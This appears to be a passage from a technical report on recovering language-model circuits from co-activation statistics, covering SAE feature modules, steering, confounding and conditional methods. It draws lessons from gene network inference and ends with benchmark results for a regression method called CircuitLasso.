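The method had some success at finding heads. It found two negative name movers, heads that lower the score of the correct name, which ACDC had missed except at thresholds that also included many irrelevant heads. But it tends to select too many heads. For IOI it selected 40, compared with the accepted 26, so its precision is at most 65%. For greater-than it selected 29, compared with 9, which limits precision to 31%.

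The larger circuits performed well. When O'Neill and Bui replaced the activations of all other heads with values from corrupted prompts, the 40 IOI heads produced an average logit gap of 3.62 between the right and wrong names, compared with 3.55 for the full model and 4.11 for the accepted circuit. On greater-than, the 29 heads came closer to the full model than the accepted nine did. Some of the extra heads may be ones that earlier researchers missed, but performance alone can't show this, because a circuit with more heads keeps more of the original model. The test also keeps every connection among the selected heads, so its result would be the same for any set of edges drawn between them.

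### Modules of correlated features

Deng and colleagues keep the edges for longer and use them to sort SAE features into groups. They call these groups "components", but this report uses "modules" to avoid confusion with single nodes. Most of their experiments use Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with prompts that give three complete examples followed by an incomplete fourth, such as "The capital city of China is".

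Deng and colleagues use an SAE at each layer to split the residual stream into 16,384 features. For each prompt, they select the features that rank among the five most active on at least one token. They draw an edge from a feature to one in the next layer if the correlation between their activations across the prompt's tokens exceeds 0.9. They then remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, since these tend to be too general to interpret. The modules are the connected components of the remaining graph, ignoring edge direction.

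A correlation cutoff of 0.9 may be easy to pass in a short prompt. If two features are active on the same token and no others, their correlation across the prompt is exactly 1, however strongly each responds. All the features in adjacent layers that are active only on "China" would therefore be connected.

Some of the resulting modules nevertheless strongly affect the output, though usually only two or three per prompt. In the country task, these often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital of". Deng and colleagues steered the model by setting the features of one module to zero and raising those of another. When they zeroed the China module, raised the Nigeria module and asked for the main language of China, the model answered "English". They worded the questions differently from those they had used to find the modules, so the effect was not tied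 to one phrasing. The table shows how often steering produced the intended answer.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

In the verb task, the model had to give a verb's synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter. Steering towards the first letter worked 81% of the time and towards capitalisation 31%, but steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Some modules seem to represent something other than their label. When the researchers steered towards "sink" in questions about the past tense, the model produced "sought" and "slid", which suggests that the module represents words beginning with s. Ablating the verb modules also did more damage to other tasks, cutting accuracy on country facts from 100% to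 73%.

These rates are close to a best case, because Deng and colleagues chose the modules partly by hand, combined them differently for different tasks, and reported the steering strength that worked best. For country concepts, doubling that strength lowered success from 96% to 54%. When transcoders replaced SAEs in one trial, steering between languages worked only 27% of the time. But the country results held up in the larger Gemma 2 9B, with rates of 93%, 97% and 92%.

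To show that the grouping matters, they repeated the country task with only the most influential single feature from each module. Success fell to 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both. A group thus works better than one feature, but this does not show that correlation is a good way to choose the group. Showing that would require comparing each module with an equally large set of features active on the same prompt but chosen without regard to correlation.

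### Validating nodes and validating edges

Such a comparison would still not test the edges. A module might have features f₁, f₂ and f₃ in successive layers. In one model, f₁ activates f₂, which activates f₃. In another, the word "China" activates all three separately, and none affects the others. The correlations could be the same in both models. Setting all three features to zero removes the same contributions to the output in both, and setting them to high values adds the same contributions. Fixing every feature in a module overrides any effect the features would have had on each other.

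The steering results therefore show that a set of features can control an answer, which is useful for changing a model's behaviour. They are not evidence that information flows from one feature in the set to the next.

Huang and colleagues tested their graphs of attention heads by pruning, which means deleting some of a model's weights to make it smaller. They removed fewer weights from heads whose edges mostly stayed within one cluster of the graph. The resulting models were up to 20% better at predicting text, as measured by perplexity, than models pruned with competing ways of distributing the cuts. The graph evidently contains information about which heads matter, but the researchers did not cut any edge to see whether the head at the other end changed.

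To test the edge from f₁ to f₂, the researcher sets f₁ to zero, leaves the rest of the residual stream at that layer unchanged, and lets the model compute f₂ in the next layer. If f₂ does not change, f₁ had no effect on it for that input. Because the graph has no features between adjacent layers, this measures a direct effect relative to the graph's nodes. For components further apart, the same procedure would measure a total effect.

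The test also needs a control, in which the same procedure is applied to uncorrelated pairs from the same layers that are active about as often and as strongly. If f₁ affects its correlated partners no more than it affects the matched ones, correlation has not helped to find edges. A single ablation of f₁ shows its effect on every feature in the next layer, so the number of ablations grows in proportion to the number of features, not the number of pairs.

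Balcells and colleagues carried out a version of this test. They first computed four measures for features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens: Pearson's correlation, Jaccard similarity, and two that they call sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is, and necessity is how often the earlier one is active when the later one is. They state that none of these measures can establish that one feature contributes to another. They then ablated earlier features and measured the change in later ones. Correlated features often did affect each other, but Pearson's correlation was only weakly related to the size of the effect. They conclude that their graph "should primarily be considered correlational".

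Some of the edges in their graph may not reflect computation, even though they appear to. For example, a feature for Estonia in layer 2 was almost never active unless two features in layer 1 were also active, one for countries and places in the Baltic region and the other for place names, especially in Estonia. Balcells and colleagues describe this pattern as resembling an AND gate. But any mention of Estonia is also a mention of a Baltic country and a place name, so we would expect the same pattern if all three features responded to the text independently.

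Even an edge that passes an ablation test may not involve much processing. Balcells and colleagues traced a feature for panic through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 or more at every step. Probably one layer writes a direction into the residual stream, which carries it forward, and each layer's SAE detects it again. Ablating the feature in one layer would then weaken it in the next, even though the model has done nothing with it in between. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most residual-stream features changed little from layer to layer, and describes how to match them by comparing SAE weights, without activation data. The modules of Deng and colleagues also consist of residual-stream features with very high correlations between adjacent layers, so some of their edges probably connect a feature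 to a later copy of itself.

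## How co-activation arises without an edge, and edges without co-activation

A feature and its later copy correlate strongly even if the layers between them do nothing with the feature. Common input, indirect paths and the choice of prompts can also make two components co-active when neither directly affects the other. Conversely, a real edge can leave no correlation in the data. A stricter cut-off doesn't solve either problem, because false edges can have stronger correlations than true ones.

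### Common input

Take the earlier chain, in which a feeds b with strength 0.8 and b feeds c with strength 0.5. Now add two components, d and e, that share a source s but do not affect each other:

d = 0.9s + w
e = 0.9s + y

Here s, d and e have variance 1, and w and y are unrelated to s and to each other. The covariance of d and e is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and their correlation is also 0.81 because both standard deviations are 1.

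| Pair | Direct edge? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| d and e | no | 0.81 |
| a and b | yes | 0.80 |
| b and c | yes | 0.50 |
| a and c | no | 0.40 |

A cut-off of 0.6 keeps the false edge between d and e and drops the true edge from b to c. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 recovers the true edge, but the false one stays. Raising it far enough to remove the false edge would remove every true edge as well.

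If the common source s is a node in the graph, a researcher can adjust for it. In a language model, however, the most obvious common source is the text, and a graph of heads or features contains at best a partial record of it.

*Towards Universality* (2024) measured correlations between features in two models that pass no signals to each other, so common input is the only possible explanation. The study ran the same million tokens through Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, which has no attention heads. For each SAE feature in Pythia, it looked for the most strongly correlated of about 590,000 features in Mamba. These matches can identify features that respond to the same inputs, but none of them can be an edge. The same procedure could serve as a control for a co-activation graph. If two Pythia features correlate no more strongly with each other than with their best matches in Mamba, the shared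 text may be enough to explain the correlation.

### Indirect paths

In a linear chain, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the way, which is why a and c correlate at 0.4. If each link had a correlation of 0.9, components two links apart would correlate at 0.81 and those three links apart at 0.73. Indirect pairs also outnumber direct ones in long chains. A chain with one component in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 11 direct edges and 55 pairs that are connected only indirectly.

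*Correlations reveal the hierarchical organization of biological networks with latent variables* (Häusler, 2024) gives an idea of how much indirect pairs matter in gene networks. Häusler ranked pairs of transcription factors and target genes by their correlation, then revised the ranking according to whether another transcription factor could explain each link. On simulated data from the fifth DREAM challenge, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many of the highest-ranked edges are true, by 50%. However, where several interdependent factors regulated the same gene, the correction moved some of the indirect links to that gene up the list instead of down.

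### Features that pass through

The residual stream can produce even higher correlations than these. Let pᵢ be the strength of some direction in the stream after layer i, and nᵢ what layer i adds along that direction:

pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ + nᵢ

If nᵢ is unrelated to pᵢ₋₁ and has 5% as much variance, the correlation between pᵢ₋₁ and pᵢ is 1/√1.05, or about 0.98. The correlation increases as the layer adds less, reaching 1 when it adds nothing.

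Estimates of how many SAE features are copies of earlier ones vary. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. By this standard, fewer than half of the features in GPT-2 small pass through at each layer, and only about a fifth do in the later layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* found the opposite trend in Gemma 2 2B, where few new features appear after layer 18 and most come from the layer before. The two studies used different models and SAEs, and the Gemma study used a looser criterion, which only required the most similar earlier feature to be active at the same time. Copying may be more common in larger models, where *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that the streams at adjacent layers are more alike and features are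 active at more layers.

The Gemma study also describes a way to separate old features from new ones. It compares a feature's direction with the features of three other SAEs, trained on the previous layer's stream, the attention output and the MLP output. If only the stream SAE has a close match, the feature was probably there already. If only the attention or MLP SAE has one, the layer probably created the feature. If the stream SAE and at least one of the other two have a match, the layer probably processed an existing feature. A crosscoder instead learns one set of features for many layers at once. According to Barez and colleagues, this removes duplicates and lets a persisting feature skip the layers that don't change it. Common input can still cause co-activation in a crosscoder, because two different features can respond to the same words.

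How features are trained can itself increase the match between layers. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. They report a closer correspondence between adjacent layers than other methods achieve, but note that their training partly optimises for it, so they rely mainly on ablation and steering as independent evidence.

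### Prompts that pair concepts

Suppose half of a researcher's prompts are versions of the IOI sentence, in which two people finish a meeting and one gives something away, and the other half are about the weather. A feature for meetings and a feature for giving will be active on the same prompts, so their correlation is 1. If the researcher instead writes equal numbers of prompts with both concepts, only the first, only the second, and neither, the correlation falls to 0, even though the model is the same. Some concepts, such as Estonia and the Baltic region, cannot be separated this way.

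Mixing different kinds of text has a similar effect, even if no prompt deliberately pairs anything. Two features might each be active on 80% of tokens in code and 10% of tokens in prose, and be independent of each other within each kind of text. In an equal mix, each feature is active on 45% of tokens, and both are active on 32.5%, compared with the 20% that independence would predict. Their correlation is 0.49, almost the same as for the true edge from b to c.

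Biologists have this problem when they pool tissue samples. If liver cells express two genes and brain cells express neither, the genes will correlate across a mix of liver and brain samples. They can even correlate across samples of a single tissue if the samples contain different proportions of cell types. Batch effects also create correlations, because samples processed together can share distortions that affect many genes at once. Similarly, prompts from one template or website share wording, length and formatting, which can influence many of a model's components, although its activations contain no such measurement error.

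Ravichandran, Parsana and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation of recount3 RNA-seq data improves inference of consensus and tissue-specific gene coexpression networks*, show that gene co-expression can have many common sources. They pooled 95,280 human samples and computed the principal components of expression, the patterns that account for most of the variation. Across all samples, these mainly reflected the tissue, followed by the study and database the sample came from. Within blood samples, they mainly reflected the study and database. Within skeletal muscle samples from a single project, they were associated with the donor's age, the cause of death and the technical batch. Each restriction removed one common source and exposed others. They got the best networks by correcting for these sources within each study before pooling, and by giving priority to larger studies. For tissue-specific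 networks, they also grouped samples by their estimated mix of cell types.

An interpretability researcher can similarly analyse code and prose separately, but a component that responds to the difference between them may hardly vary within either one, which would make its real edges hard to detect.

### Edges that leave no correlation

In the extreme case, A is active on every input. The probability that A and B are both on then equals the probability that B is on, so the ratio L is 1 and PMI is 0, whatever A does to B. If A's output is also constant, Pearson's correlation is undefined because A's standard deviation is zero. Yet B may depend on that constant signal to work. Wang and colleagues suspected such a dependence in GPT-2 small. Replacing A's constant output with its average would not reveal the edge either, because the average equals the original output.

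Two routes with opposite effects can also hide an edge. Suppose a has a direct effect of −0.4 on c, in addition to its indirect effect of 0.4 through b:

c = 0.5b − 0.4a + v

Substituting b = 0.8a + u gives

c = 0.5u + v

The correlation between a and c is now 0, even though a direct edge connects them. The total effect is also 0, so ablating a and letting b respond would not reveal the edge. To detect it, the researcher has to change a while holding b constant. The new edge also makes the edge from b to c harder to detect. The strength of that edge is still 0.5, but the correlation between b and c falls from 0.5 to about 0.2, because b tends to be high when a is high, and a now lowers c directly.

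Exact cancellation need not be a coincidence if a mechanism keeps something constant, as a thermostat does. The heater puts out more heat on cold days, so its output may have almost no correlation with room temperature. Partial cancellation can also push an edge's correlation below a cut-off. With a direct effect of −0.3 instead of −0.4, the correlation between a and c would be only 0.11.

A connection may also matter only on rare inputs. If c copies a on 1% of tokens and is unrelated to it on the rest, and the variance of each stays the same throughout, their correlation is 0.01. This is detectable with enough tokens, but almost any cut-off would discard it. SAE features are mostly inactive, so there are often too few examples. Balcells and colleagues found that at least 96% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small were active together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens.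 With 10 million tokens, the figure was still 86%. They warn that correlations based on so few joint activations may be spurious.

Gene network inference can also make errors when the data lack a relevant condition. Marbach, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, tested some predicted edges for the bacterium *E. coli* in the laboratory. They confirmed 10 of 12 predicted targets of purR, a regulator involved in a basic process that many conditions affect. They confirmed none for rhaR, which controls the breakdown of the sugar rhamnose, a process that no experiment in the data had specifically tested. However, they confirmed four of seven predicted targets of a regulator that responds to copper, although the data contained no test of copper either.

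Sometimes the recorded quantity is a poor measure of the signal. The same study found that the mRNA levels of transcription factors and their targets tend to correlate in *E. coli* but not in yeast, where cells do more to regulate a factor's activity after making its mRNA. A researcher who records only the strength of an attention head's output could miss an edge for a similar reason. The output might vary in direction but not in strength, and a later component might respond to the direction.

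Better statistics cannot recover an edge that leaves no trace in the data. *Assessment of Network Inference Methods* examined the true edges that every submission to a DREAM challenge with 100-gene networks missed. Each of the five networks had 32 to 78 such edges, of which 56% to 86% were impossible to infer from the data with any method.

### Fan-out, fan-in and cascade errors

In *Revealing strengths and weaknesses of methods for gene network inference*, Marbach, Prill and colleagues (2010) examined which of these mistakes inference methods make, using 29 teams' submissions to the third DREAM challenge. As organisers, they had built 15 networks of 10, 50 or 100 genes, copying the wiring from parts of known *E. coli* and yeast networks, and simulated each gene's mRNA and protein levels. The teams received noisy mRNA levels, but no protein levels, for the undisturbed network, for a knockout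 and a knockdown (a halving of the maximum rate of expression) of every gene, and for the network's recovery from broader disturbances. The teams did not know the wiring, and the organisers did not know which methods the teams had used until after scoring the results.

Each team ranked the possible edges by confidence. Marbach, Prill and colleagues converted the ranks to a scale from 100% for the top edge to 0% for the bottom one. They then looked at motifs, which are small wiring patterns, here of three genes. For each position in a motif, they compared the median confidence with that of similar pairs in the network as a whole, such as all true edges or all unconnected pairs. They found three systematic errors:

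- Fan-out error: one gene regulates two others, and the method predicts an edge between those two.
- Fan-in error: several genes regulate the same gene, and the method gives these true edges less confidence than other true edges.
- Cascade error: one gene regulates a second, which regulates a third, and the method predicts a shortcut from the first to the third.

Common input causes the fan-out error, and an indirect path causes the cascade error. In the IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 read the same signal from the duplicate-token heads, so a co-activation method may make a fan-out error by connecting a layer 7 head to a layer 8 head. The false edge from the duplicate-token heads to the name movers is a cascade error.

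The fan-in error causes a method to miss edges because each input masks the effects of the others. The method in fourth place on the 100-gene networks gave a median confidence of 97% to the edge of a gene with a single regulator, but 46% to the edges of genes with nine regulators, which is no better than guessing. The number of genes that a regulator controlled did not affect how well methods found its edges.

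A component that sums many inputs may correlate only weakly with each one. If it sums n independent inputs of equal strength, its correlation with each is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four inputs and 0.33 for nine. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small reads a stream that contains the outputs of 143 earlier heads and MLP layers, plus the token's initial vector. If these 144 inputs were equal and independent, each correlation would be only 0.08. Real inputs are neither equal nor independent. Inputs that share a source will correlate more strongly with the head, but so will components with the same source whose output the head doesn't use.

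Correlation can also fail to reveal an edge when a component has only two inputs and responds to their combination. Suppose a component is active when exactly one of its two inputs is active, and each input is independently active half the time. The component's correlation with either input is then 0, although it depends entirely on both.

Different methods made different errors. The winning method relied mainly on the knockouts and predicted an edge from A to B if B's expression changed significantly when A was missing. According to the supplement to the 2010 study, this treats every such change as a direct effect. In transformer terms, the method measured total effects, and it made some of the strongest cascade errors. But it was the most robust to fan-in, apparently because it assumed nothing about how regulators combine, whereas many others assumed simple and often linear combinations.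 The second-, third- and fourth-place methods all made fan-out errors. The third and fourth also seemed unable to infer direction, which in a transformer follows from the order of the layers.

*GeneNetWeaver* (Schaffter, Marbach and Floreano, 2011) reports a similar split among six well-known methods. Two methods based on mutual information and one based on regression predicted false edges between genes with a common regulator. Three based on knockouts predicted false shortcuts. One of these included a step to remove shortcuts, but the step made no noticeable difference. On 500-gene networks, the knockout methods were less accurate for yeast than for *E. coli* because the yeast networks contained more cascades. A method's score on one network may therefore poorly predict its performance on a network with different wiring.

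Avoiding cascade errors without missing true edges is also hard. In a feed-forward loop, one gene regulates another both directly and through a third. In the fifth DREAM challenge, Marbach, Costello and colleagues found that methods based on correlation or mutual information were better at detecting the edges of such loops than regression and Bayesian network methods, but predicted more false shortcuts in cascades. The difference arises because regression and Bayesian network methods favour regulators that make independent contributions. This trade-off matters for transformers because the last component in any cascade could also read the first one's output directly from the residual stream, which would make the cascade a feed-forward loop.

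## Removing indirect effects with conditional statistics

Regression methods avoid many false shortcuts because they use conditional statistics, which measure whether two components still vary together after controlling for others. In the chain from a through b to c, conditioning on b should reduce the correlation of 0.4 between a and c to 0 without any intervention.

### Partial correlation

The partial correlation of a and c given b is the correlation between the parts of a and c that b does not predict. To find it, one can fit a straight line that predicts a from b, fit another that predicts c from b, and correlate the errors. The result depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

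r(a,c | b) = [ r(a,c) − r(a,b) · r(b,c) ] / √[ (1 − r(a,b)²) · (1 − r(b,c)²) ]

The subtracted product is the part of the correlation that the route through b explains. In the chain, this is the whole correlation, so subtracting it leaves zero. The table applies the formula to the examples from the previous section.

| Pair | Adjusted for | Correlation | Partial correlation | Direct edge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
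| a and b | c | 0.80 | 0.76 | yes |
| b and c | a | 0.50 | 0.33 | yes |
| a and c | b | 0.40 | 0 | no |
| d and e | their source s | 0.81 | 0 | no |
| a and c, with an added direct effect of −0.4 | b | 0 | −0.27 | yes |

A cut-off of 0.3 now separates the true edges of the original chain from the false ones, which no cut-off on the correlations could do. The last row shows that adjustment can also reveal an edge that two opposing routes had hidden.

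Adjusting for the wrong component, however, can create an edge. Suppose x and y are unrelated, but both feed z and each has a correlation of 0.6 with it. The partial correlation of x and y given z is −0.36/0.64, or about −0.56. If z is high although x is low, y is probably high, so x and y become related once z is known. When testing an edge into a component, a researcher should therefore adjust only for components that come before it. The layer order of a transformer makes this easy, but biologists often don't know which genes come first.

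### From three components to a network

With many components, one can adjust each pair for all the others at once. Let Σ be the matrix of covariances between all components and θᵢⱼ the entries of its inverse. Then

r(i,j | all others) = −θᵢⱼ / √(θᵢᵢ θⱼⱼ)

so an entry of 0 in the inverse means no edge. This approach adjusts for later components as well as earlier ones, and would therefore connect x and y. The inverse also doesn't exist when there are more genes than samples, which is the usual situation in gene expression data. The graphical lasso gets around this by adding a penalty that pushes small entries to 0. Even so, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *False Discovery Rates in Biological Networks*, warn that the standard estimators for such graphs are prone to large numbers of false discoveries.

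ARACNE, an established method for gene networks, instead prunes a graph of pairwise associations. It computes the mutual information between genes, drops low values, and deletes the weakest edge of every remaining triangle. The justification is the data processing inequality. If a affects c only through b, then

I(a; c) ≤ min[ I(a; b), I(b; c) ]

because b can't pass on more information about a than it has. If activity in the chain follows a normal distribution, the mutual information is 0.74 bits for a and b, 0.21 for b and c, and 0.13 for a and c. ARACNE correctly deletes the edge between a and c.

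But the weakest edge of a triangle can be real, and at its strictest setting ARACNE deletes one true edge from every feed-forward loop. It can also delete true edges where there is no such loop. Suppose a feeds three components with a strength of 0.7 each, and each of them feeds c with a strength of 0.4. The three routes add up, so the correlation between a and c is 3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.84. Each intermediate component has a correlation of 0.79 with c but only 0.70 with a. ARACNE would delete all three true edges from a and keep the false edge from a to c. The IOI circuit has parallel routes of this kind, since several S-inhibition heads pass the signal to the name movers.

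Regression handles this case correctly because it can adjust for all three intermediate components together. *TIGRESS* (Haury, Mordelet and colleagues, 2012) describes the general approach of predicting each target gene from all candidate transcription factors and giving a high score only to factors needed for the prediction. An indirect regulator should score low because the direct regulators already supply its information.

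TIGRESS makes its predictions with least angle regression, which starts with no factors and adds them one at a time. Its choices can be unstable when factors are correlated. Haury and colleagues therefore repeat the regression many times on random halves of the samples, after rescaling the factors' expression by random amounts. A factor's score depends on how often and how early the regression selects it. In one of their examples, a factor was the first choice in 57% of runs and among the first two in 81%. If each run stopped after two steps, the factor's score would be the average of these two frequencies, 0.69.

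GENIE3 replaces the linear formula with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that split the samples by the expression of different factors. It scores each factor by how much that factor improves the trees' predictions. This allows for nonlinear effects, although Haury and colleagues note that the theory behind selecting factors this way is poorly understood.

### The dispute over deconvolution and silencing

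In August 2013, *Nature Biotechnology* published two methods that promised to remove indirect effects from almost any matrix of associations. The first was network deconvolution, which Feizi, Marbach and colleagues presented in *Network deconvolution as a general method to distinguish direct dependencies in networks* (2013, corrected in 2015). It assumes that the observed matrix G is the sum of direct effects D, effects along two links, effects along three links, and so on:

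G = D + D² + D³ + … = D(I − D)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Solving for D gives

D = G(I + G)⁻¹

In the chain, the total effects are 0.8 from a to b, 0.5 from b to c and 0.4 from a to c. Given these, the method returns the correct direct effects of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.

For correlations, the assumption is wrong. A correlation has no direction, so the sum includes paths that go from a to b, back to a, and on to b again, although no signal in the chain does this. If the diagonal of G is set to 0, the formula returns the entries of the inverse correlation matrix with their signs reversed. It therefore correctly gives 0 for a and c, but so does partial correlation. The infinite sum also doesn't converge for this chain. Network deconvolution avoids this by first scaling the associations down, which changes the answer. If all three correlations are halved, which is enough for convergence, the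 formula gives 0.45 for a and b, 0.22 for b and c, and 0.13 for a and c, so the false edge between a and c is weakened but not removed.

The other method was silencing, by Barzel and Barabási. It starts from a matrix G that records how much each node responds to a change in each other node, with 1s on the diagonal, and estimates the direct responses as

S = [ G − I + diag((G − I)G) ] G⁻¹

where diag keeps only the diagonal entries. Given the chain's true responses, silencing also returns exactly 0.8, 0.5 and 0. But Barzel and Barabási also used correlations in place of responses. With the chain's correlations, the formula still gives 0 for a and c, but it gives 0.44 for the response of a to b and 0.24 for the response of b to a. The true values are 0 and 0.8, so the stronger effect points in the wrong direction.

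When G contains correlations, silencing multiplies each row of the inverse correlation matrix by q − 1, where q is the sum of the squared correlations between the row's node and all other nodes. If q equals 1, the node loses all the edges in its row, however strong.

Bastiaens, Westerhoff, Kholodenko and colleagues (2015) objected to this substitution in *Silence on the relevant literature and errors in implementation*. They showed that silencing was a variant of modular response analysis, an older method that works from responses to perturbations. They said it was an error to use statistical similarity as a proxy for such responses, and that Barzel and Barabási had overestimated silencing's performance.

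The computational biologist Lior Pachter and his student Nicolas Bray criticised network deconvolution in a series of blog posts. The bioinformatics company Seven Bridges summarised their charges in *Lior Pachter, biological networks, and the future of science*. Pachter and Bray alleged that the results were not reproducible, that the mathematics differed from the description and was less generally useful than the paper claimed, and that a supplementary figure had changed without notice. Feizi and colleagues replied.

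In 2015, Feizi and colleagues corrected six numbers in their paper. They had scaled by the largest eigenvalue (a measure of how much a matrix can stretch a vector) of the observed network, but their supplement specified using the direct network's. Most of the corrections favoured their method. Its reported advantage over other ways of inferring gene networks rose from 22–75% to 25–87%, although one result in a different application fell slightly. They also added a figure to show that performance on the DREAM data was robust to the choice of scaling.

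A method can therefore improve a ranking of gene pairs even if its derivation doesn't apply to the data, but the improvement doesn't justify reading its output as direct effects. Gerritse's *Network deconvolution* lists inverse covariance, partial correlation and the graphical lasso as alternatives. These methods at least make assumptions about correlations, and a researcher can check what happens when those assumptions fail.

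### Errors, hidden sources and near copies

Partial correlation removed the false edge between a and c because b was recorded exactly. Suppose instead that the record of b contains an unrelated error with a variance of 0.25. The correlation between a and b falls from 0.8 to about 0.72, and the correlation between b and c from 0.5 to about 0.45. Their product is now 0.32, but a and c still have a correlation of 0.4. The partial correlation of a and c is

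(0.4 − 0.32) / √(0.488 × 0.8) ≈ 0.13

The noisy record of b accounts for only part of the indirect effect, and the rest looks like a direct edge.

More data makes this worse. With 100 samples, a partial correlation of 0.13 is about 1.3 standard errors from 0, so a standard test would probably not detect it. With 1,000 samples it is about 4 standard errors from 0, and with 10,000 about 13. The test then correctly shows that the partial correlation isn't 0, but we would be wrong to infer an edge from that.

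A language model's activations contain no measurement error, but a researcher may still have an imperfect record of the mediating component. An SAE feature may capture only part of the signal that passes from one layer to the next, and averaging over tokens discards information about where a component was active. In either case, conditioning on this record can leave some of the indirect effect in place.

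No adjustment is possible for a component that the record omits completely. When s is missing, d and e keep their full correlation of 0.81. Gene expression data often omit important influences. In *E. coli gene regulatory networks are inconsistent with gene expression data*, Larsen, Röttger and colleagues found only a modest correlation between transcription factors and their known targets. The correlation was positive even for factors that repress their targets, although repression alone should make it negative. Some other influence may be raising and lowering the expression of both the factor and its target.

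Partial correlation also has trouble when one component nearly copies another. Suppose b has a correlation of 0.98 with a, as with features that pass through the residual stream almost unchanged, and b feeds c with a strength of 0.5. The partial correlation of b and c given a is only 0.11, because a already predicts nearly all of b's variation. If we add a recording error with a variance of 0.04 to b, the partial correlation for the true edge from b to c falls to 0.08 and the one for the false edge from a to c rises to 0.08, so the two edges can't be told apart. If b is an exact copy of a, the formula becomes 0/0, and observational data can't determine which one feeds c, no matter how much we collect.

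Regression has the same difficulty with collinear features, which vary together so closely that one can replace the other as a predictor. If an SAE splits a concept into two features that are always active together, any division of the weight between them predicts later activity equally well, so a sparse regression may pick either one. Repeating the regression on random subsets of the data, as TIGRESS does, might select each feature half the time, and both could fall below a selection cut-off that a single feature would have passed.

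### Controlling false discoveries in gene networks

Researchers may accept some false edges if they know roughly how many there are. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false edges among those a method reports. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) introduced a way to control this rate with artificial variables called knockoffs, which can be made without new data. Each knockoff correlates with the other predictors much as a real variable does, but it contributes no information of its own about the target.

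To find the regulators of a gene, one fits a model that contains every candidate factor and its knockoff. Let W be a factor's importance in the model minus the importance of its knockoff. A factor with no connection to the gene, given the other factors, is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false:

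estimated false discovery rate = (1 + number of factors with W ≤ −t) / (number of factors with W ≥ t)

If 40 factors score above the cut-off t and 3 score below −t, the estimate is 4/40, or 10%. A later version, model-X knockoffs, makes no assumption about how the factors affect the gene but needs a good model of how the factors vary together.

Kernfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference*, applied this version to gene expression data. It let them account for nonlinear responses, indirect effects through measured genes, and any other variables the user supplies. They also adjusted their estimates for gold standards that cover only some of the true edges. When they compared the inferred edges with binding experiments and other gold standards, the false discovery rate was still higher than the method's reported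 rate.

Kernfeld and colleagues concluded that unmeasured confounding, or common input missing from the data, is a major cause of false discoveries, since the method already accounted for several other sources of error. The gold standards could also contribute, because yeast factors sometimes regulate genes without detectable binding nearby, and a comparison with binding data would count those edges as false. But this is less likely to explain errors measured against other kinds of gold standards.

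Removing common sources of variation before looking for edges may help. Parsana, Ruberman and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing confounding artifacts in reconstruction of gene co-expression networks*, showed that correcting for principal components can reduce false discoveries. But Kernfeld (2025), in the blog post *Gene regulatory network inference is a venus fly trap for quants*, describes an attempt to remove batch effects that lowered the area under the precision-recall curve and eliminated about 95% of the method's power to detect edges. Too few edges remained to tell whether the error estimates had improved. Kernfeld concludes that "modeling details will not matter until we have adequate data".

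### CircuitLasso

Language models avoid some of these problems, since their activations are exact and their order of computation is known. CircuitLasso, the regression method that Yin and colleagues published in June 2026, uses both advantages. Let X be a matrix with one row per component and one column per prompt. The method finds the weights A that minimise

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where A[i,j] is the weight from component i to component j. The first term is the error made in predicting each component from earlier ones. The second is the lasso penalty, the sum of the absolute weights multiplied by λ, which pushes small weights to exactly 0.

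Methods that infer directed graphs usually need a constraint to prevent cycles, which makes the optimisation difficult. CircuitLasso uses the layer order instead, so the problem splits into separate regressions that are easy to solve, none of which adjusts for later components. Yin and colleagues add that, because CircuitLasso does not have to infer the order, it avoids a known flaw in the testing of general graph-learning methods. On some synthetic benchmarks, those methods had succeeded because components later in the causal order had higher variance, and sorting by variance alone often did as well.

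The penalty works well on the chain. With the average squared error, the regression for c gives a weight of 0 to a and 0.5 − λ/2 to b, so it finds the right edge as long as λ is below 1. If b is recorded with the error of variance 0.25, removing the false edge from a takes a λ of about 0.44, which still leaves the edge from b. But if d and e share a hidden source and d comes first, removing the false edge between them takes a λ of 1.62, which also removes every true edge in the chain.

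The penalty removes weak dependencies, whether they come from missing components or from real but small effects. Yin and colleagues therefore call the resulting graph "a useful and conservative map" of the strongest dependencies. But a hidden source can also produce a strong dependency, which the penalty will keep.

They tested CircuitLasso on 16 synthetic cases and the IOI task from InterpBench, a benchmark of transformers with known circuits. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP) and its refinement EAP-IG, which use gradients to estimate the effect of interfering with each edge. They scored each method by structural Hamming distance, which here counts missing and extra edges, so lower is better. The last two columns of the table pool the 16 synthetic cases.

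| Method | Mean distance | Mean runtime | True edges found (recall) | Inferred edges that are true (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 43% | 76% |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 50% | 75% |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 33% | 56% |

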